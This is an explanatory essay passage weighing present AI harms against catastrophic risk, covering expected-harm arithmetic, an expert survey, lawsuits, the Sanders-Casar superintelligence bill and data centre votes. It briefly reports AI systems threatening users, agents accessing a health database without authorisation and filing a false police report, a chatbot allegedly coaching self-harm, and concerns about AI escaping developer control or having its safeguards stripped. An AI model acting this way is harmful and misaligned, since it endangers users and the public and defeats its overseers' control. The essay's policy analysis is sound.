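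Richards and colleagues reply that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager would justify almost anything. Price accepts that tiny probabilities cause this problem, but says the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle also requires less than Richards and colleagues suggest, because we could take a danger seriously and still spend most of the money on something else.

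### Comparing expected harm

One way to set priorities is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability. Suppose faulty hospital software is certain to kill 1,000 people a year for five years, and AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people in that time.

Hospital software: 1 × 5,000 = 5,000 expected deaths

Disaster: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

The disaster counts for twice as much as the software if its probability is 1%, but only a fifth as much if it is 0.1%. The two are equal at 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that. Loi and colleagues call such estimates false precision because they come from surveys of experts, not counts of past cases.

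Even if we knew reliably which expected harm was larger, we still wouldn't know where to spend money. Suppose $10 million spent on the hospital software would prevent 500 deaths, a tenth of the total, while the same amount spent on preventing the disaster would only cut its probability from 1% to 0.99%, saving 100 expected lives. The money should then go to the hospital software, even though the disaster is the larger expected harm.

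Both harms in this example are deaths, but most of the harms that critics describe are not. Suppose 400,000 people are certain to receive false debt notices, and there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. The risk of disaster is worse if one death is worse than 400 false debt notices, but no one can determine that by arithmetic. It is even harder to say how many novels a company would have to use without consent, or how many couriers would have to live at an employer's mercy, to equal one death. Whoever does the calculation has to choose these exchange rates, and they largely determine the result.

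Loi and colleagues go further and reject such exchanges where basic rights are concerned, because they hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation. A defender of the method can answer that governments make these trades whenever they pass a budget, and should make them openly. That is a good reason to write the exchange rates down, but it doesn't give people who disagree about the rates a reason to accept the same ones.

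### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to put many kinds of harm on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

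The table shows three of the five risks the experts rated most severe. The first two percentages are average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030, and the last is the share of all experts who put the risk among their top three concerns.

| Risk | Severity | Catastrophe, no new safeguards | Catastrophe, practical safeguards | Top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
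| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying itself. "Power centralisation" is close to the critics' claim about a few companies, though it also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Their severity scores are almost the same, at 21.5% and 18%, with widely overlapping margins of error. The experts evidently didn't think that taking one seriously meant playing down the other.

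The study's 18% chance of catastrophe covers much more than mass death. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that the harm from a permanent dictatorship might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

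The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some volunteered for the study, and they rated severity only in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

Overreliance on AI, which is close to the critics' fourth claim, ranked 8th among the experts' concerns but 20th in severity. Part of the gap may arise because every expert could name any risk as a concern, but only specialists rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts cared about something the severity scale didn't fully capture. That seems likely, because the scale's ten kinds of harm included deaths, financial loss, discrimination and damage to privacy, but not the loss of skill or independent judgment. A person who can no longer do her job without AI, or who lets it decide whether she should leave her husband,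 would barely affect a severity rating unless this led to some other harm.

### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and extinction risk have some of the same causes, so work on one can help with the other. One cause is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. For example, an American health system wanted an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm used past spending as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. A much more capable system that pursued the wrong measure could do far greater damage.

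Competition and weak accountability are other shared causes. Microsoft rushed out the Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Competitive pressure might also lead a company to release a dangerous system before testing it properly. The Delphi panel put competition between AI developers among the five most severe risks, which lends this some support.

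Loi and colleagues answer that shared causes don't guarantee shared priorities. They agree that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argue that this "breaks down" when people treat existential risk as categorically more important. They blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On that view, if trillions of future lives are at stake, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs anything we could do for people now.

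Suppose a public agency has 100 days a year to audit AI systems. It could test whether hiring software rejects disabled applicants, or whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Weak accountability underlies both dangers, and one agency can deal with both, but a day spent on one test can't be spent on the other. An agency that strictly followed the longtermist calculation would spend all 100 days on weapons. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the split between safety and ethics already influences which risks governments and companies prioritize and which they sideline.

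This objection is strong against anyone who gives extinction absolute priority, but many people who fear catastrophe don't. Price wants both kinds of risk on the agenda. Brauner and Chan admit that the two sometimes require different work, but they want more money for research on both AI's social effects and its safety. Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, has also endorsed a declaration against AI monopolies. None of them says how the agency should divide its 100 days. Hiring software is already rejecting people, so the agency has reason to spend some of those days on it even if the experts' estimates for weapons are right.

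## Remedies that serve both concerns and remedies that conflict

An agency with only 100 days for audits has to choose between auditing for present harms and auditing for catastrophic risk. A law can sometimes reduce both, but some laws reduce one and increase the other. The table shows how seven remedies would probably affect the four present-day harms and catastrophic risk.

| Remedy | Concentrated power | Loss of choice | Creators' loss of control | Dependence and lost skill | Catastrophic risk |
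|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Little effect | Helps people who can prove a loss | Helps where copyright law does | Little effect | Lowers it somewhat |
| Disclosure and audits | Helps regulators act | Helps people contest decisions | Shows whose work a company used | Little effect | Lowers it if someone acts on the findings |
| Antitrust action | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Makes switching easier | Could go either way |
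| Public computing | Helps a little | Adds an alternative | Little effect | Adds an alternative | Could go either way |
| Open release | Helps | Helps | Makes works harder to withdraw | Reduces lock-in but not deskilling | Raises misuse, may make coups harder |
| Licensing | May make it worse | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions | Little effect | Lowers it |
| Pause or ban | May protect today's leaders | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers it if other countries join |

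### Liability

If a court can make an AI company pay for the harm its systems do, the company has a financial reason to prevent it. This works best for people who can show what they lost, such as the authors whose books Anthropic pirated. It does little for a courier who keeps quiet for fear of losing her account, since she has no loss to show a court.

Liability is also a weak deterrent to catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $5 billion a year and the company $250 million. If it cost $2 billion a year, the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

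Compulsory insurance might help, because insurers would charge careless companies more. But Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies.

### Disclosure and outside audits

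Disclosure rules would make companies report accidents, test results and the sources of their training data. Outside auditors would check the reports and test the systems. A rejected applicant could then learn whether software was used to assess her, and a regulator could learn whether a new model helps people make weapons.

Outside evaluators already do some of this work. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

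Audits cost little compared with training a frontier model and take nothing away from users, so they have fewer drawbacks than the other remedies. But they only help if someone acts on the findings. Australian officials knew that a tribunal had ruled against Robodebt's method but kept sending debt notices.

### Antitrust action

Competition authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive deals and make a dominant company open its products to rivals. These measures are the most direct remedy for concentrated power, and they make it easier to leave a supplier. But they could also speed up gradual disempowerment, which competition drives, and make it harder for companies to agree to slow down.

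A lawsuit from September 2026 tests that last point. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company didn't need to wait for one.

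Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accept that any company may slow down alone. That concession matters little if a company that slows down alone loses its customers. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. But the subscribers also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation. A law that slowed every company equally would not require a private agreement, and elected officials, rather than the four companies, would decide its terms.

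### Public computing resources

A government could buy AI chips and let universities, small companies and public agencies use them. Many countries could afford a large data centre, though it would be small compared with what the five hyperscalers own and would probably run on Nvidia's chips.

Its effect on catastrophic risk depends on who uses it. Researchers could study dangerous behaviour without a company's permission. A government could also use the computers to train its own frontier model, which would add another competitor to the race.

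### Open release or restricted access

When a company keeps a powerful model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, ban users, correct faults and withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

Suppose ten million people download a model and one in a million of them wants to make a weapon with it. Ten dangerous people then have the model permanently. If the company had instead kept the model on its own servers and its monitors caught 90% of such users, about one would have escaped detection. This is the best argument for restriction, and it gets stronger as models become more capable.

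The case for open release starts from the same fact. Because nobody can take the model back, its maker has less power over the people who use it. Open release also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the most capable AI. Such a monopoly is the danger described in the argument about coups. And researchers can examine an open-weight model without the maker's consent.

Supporters of open release can also argue that keeping a model closed does not reliably prevent misuse. People have tricked closed models into ignoring their safeguards, and thieves could steal the parameters of a poorly secured one. Many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them, but it also helps defenders fix them, and a small hospital may need that help more than a large company does.

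The two sides could agree about many models. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, withholding another one prevents little misuse. Publishing the first model that gives amateurs a dangerous ability is much riskier, and it can't be undone, whereas a withheld model can still be published later. That is a good reason to delay publication while people prepare defences, but not a good reason to let the company decide how long to wait, since it earns money from the delay.

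Under supervised access, the company would keep the model's parameters, but an independent body would set the rules for who could use the model and how closely they could examine it. Approved researchers could study it in a secure facility, and customers who lost access would be told why and could appeal. Pettit would probably regard those customers as freer, because the company could no longer cut them off at will. They would still depend on a model they couldn't keep, and the independent body would need enough expertise to disagree with the company.

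Public ownership would go further by giving a government the model itself. Voters can remove a government, which they can't do to Anthropic's founders or trustees. But a coup might start with a head of state who has exclusive control of the most capable AI, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer need their citizens. A publicly owned model would therefore need courts, legislators and staff who could refuse an order. Several countries could own it jointly so that no single leader could command it, though they might struggle to agree quickly.

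### Licensing of developers

A licensing system would require developers to satisfy a regulator before building or selling a powerful model. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed a version that would exempt narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Developers could build more capable systems only after showing "a capable independent authority" that they could control them, according to Marcus (2026) in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

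Licensing could lower the risk of catastrophe, but it could also protect the companies that can afford the tests and the lawyers. Exempting smaller systems only partly solves that problem, because a newcomer would still need permission to compete with the leaders. The regulator could also use the licence to help with present harms, for example by requiring companies to give notice before withdrawing a model that other businesses depend on. Whether the regulator did so would depend on the licensed companies' influence over it.

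### A pause or a ban

A pause would temporarily stop companies from developing more capable models, and a ban would stop them indefinitely. Neither would help Derek Mobley, because existing hiring software would keep running. A pause might preserve the leading companies' advantage, or it might let others catch up. A pause would lower catastrophic risk most if developers in other countries stopped too.

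On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The nonprofits include Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long campaigned against corporate power, and the Heat Initiative, which works on children's online safety.

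They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The complaint names five such practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
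- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the public at large.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from company leaders. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs accept such warnings, writing "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", whereas many critics of corporate AI dismissed them as marketing in 2023. The plaintiffs also cite harms that have already happened, including AI agents' unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

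The leaders' statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but they say little about its size, since Amodei's 25% is one man's guess. The hacking incidents better support a court order, though perhaps a narrower one that requires companies to contain their agents. No court had ruled on the complaint by mid-November.

State governments have combined the two concerns in a similar way. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and a court order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

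Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight AI copyright cases, thinks a catastrophe caused by badly controlled AI is plausible. But in *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) calls the usual stories of rogue machines "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't point to realistic policy changes.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a ban, a pause and licensing. Sanders presents the bill as a matter of power as well as survival, saying humanity's future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

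*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

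Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate such research. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. These are serious faults in a criminal law, because programmers need to know in advance what is illegal, but better drafting could fix them. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, which would still need to specify how much automation is prohibited.

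The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection is harder to answer because he wants an AI agency and might accept a pause lasting years. He opposes a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would leave the United States behind. He prefers Aguirre's approach, which gives companies a standard they could eventually meet. The sponsors would seek international agreements and use export controls, which partly addresses his objection, but American companies would have to stop whether or not other countries agreed.

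Marcus also complains that the bill neglects current risks. The sponsors want the department to prevent unauthorised cyberattacks, which are happening now, but the duties they list for it don't cover biased hiring, copyright or market power, so breaking up the "oligarchs" would take a different law.

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, but President Trump has resisted calls for stricter oversight and could veto it.

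### Refusing data centres by vote

A town can sometimes refuse a data centre that no single resident could. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose to limit development in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Most such measures come from residents. In September, Byrne (2026) counted 38, of which 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (*Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*).

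Local councils also had more than 300 data centre moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November, according to Hunter (2026) in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*. A federal law signed in December speeds up infrastructure permits, but data centres seldom need federal permits, so state and local governments still make most of these decisions.

The votes have less force than the results suggest. Ten of the year's roughly 50 measures were advisory, and some of the others were pauses of 180 days or a year. McCauley (2026) explains in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that a December referendum in Clarksville, Arkansas, concerned up to $50 billion in bonds for a data centre's equipment, but not whether the company could build the centre.

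A town also controls only its own land. Kump (2026) argues in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* that companies are moving to places where people can't refuse. If so, the votes protect residents who can organise a petition and shift the noise and water use to those who can't. The votes don't change who owns a model, what data it was trained on or how an employer uses it. And if good sites become scarce, companies that already own data centres may gain an advantage over newcomers.

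The votes are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence, since residents' concerns include electricity, water and noise. The votes could still slow AI development if whole states followed. No state had a statewide data centre measure on its ballot in 2026, but analysts expect several newly elected governors to restrict construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026).

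### Reform and resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that both AI companies and many of their critics pay too much attention to what models can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change, which they think will be slower. If AI designed a promising drug, for example, clinical trials would still take years. They want to find out whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe, instead of assuming either that AI will remove the delay or that the delay is unavoidable.

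They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping AI in a few hands. They prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is better protected against a cyberattack, and its doctors depend less on its computer supplier. Resilience can therefore reduce both present and catastrophic harms without concentrating power.

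Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about coordinating a response when prevention fails. The burden of preparing falls on a few organisations while everyone benefits, so each organisation has a reason to leave it to others. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, for instance by agreeing in advance who will do what in an emergency.

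People who expect faster change reply that institutions may not have time to adapt. The nonprofits suing the AI companies say that AI will soon begin improving itself without human help, and METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. Some disasters may leave no chance to recover. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI will weaken the institutions that need to adapt.

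Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected their papers. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't refute this. But success at breaking into a computer is also checkable, so the gap is more reassuring about jobs and research than about cyberattacks.

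The two sides partly agree about slowing down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake. If hospitals need five years to secure their systems, and in two years anyone will be able to download a model that can attack those systems, the hospitals would be exposed for three years. A one-year pause would cut that to two years if the hospitals kept working during it, but would leave it at three if they waited until the pause ended to start.
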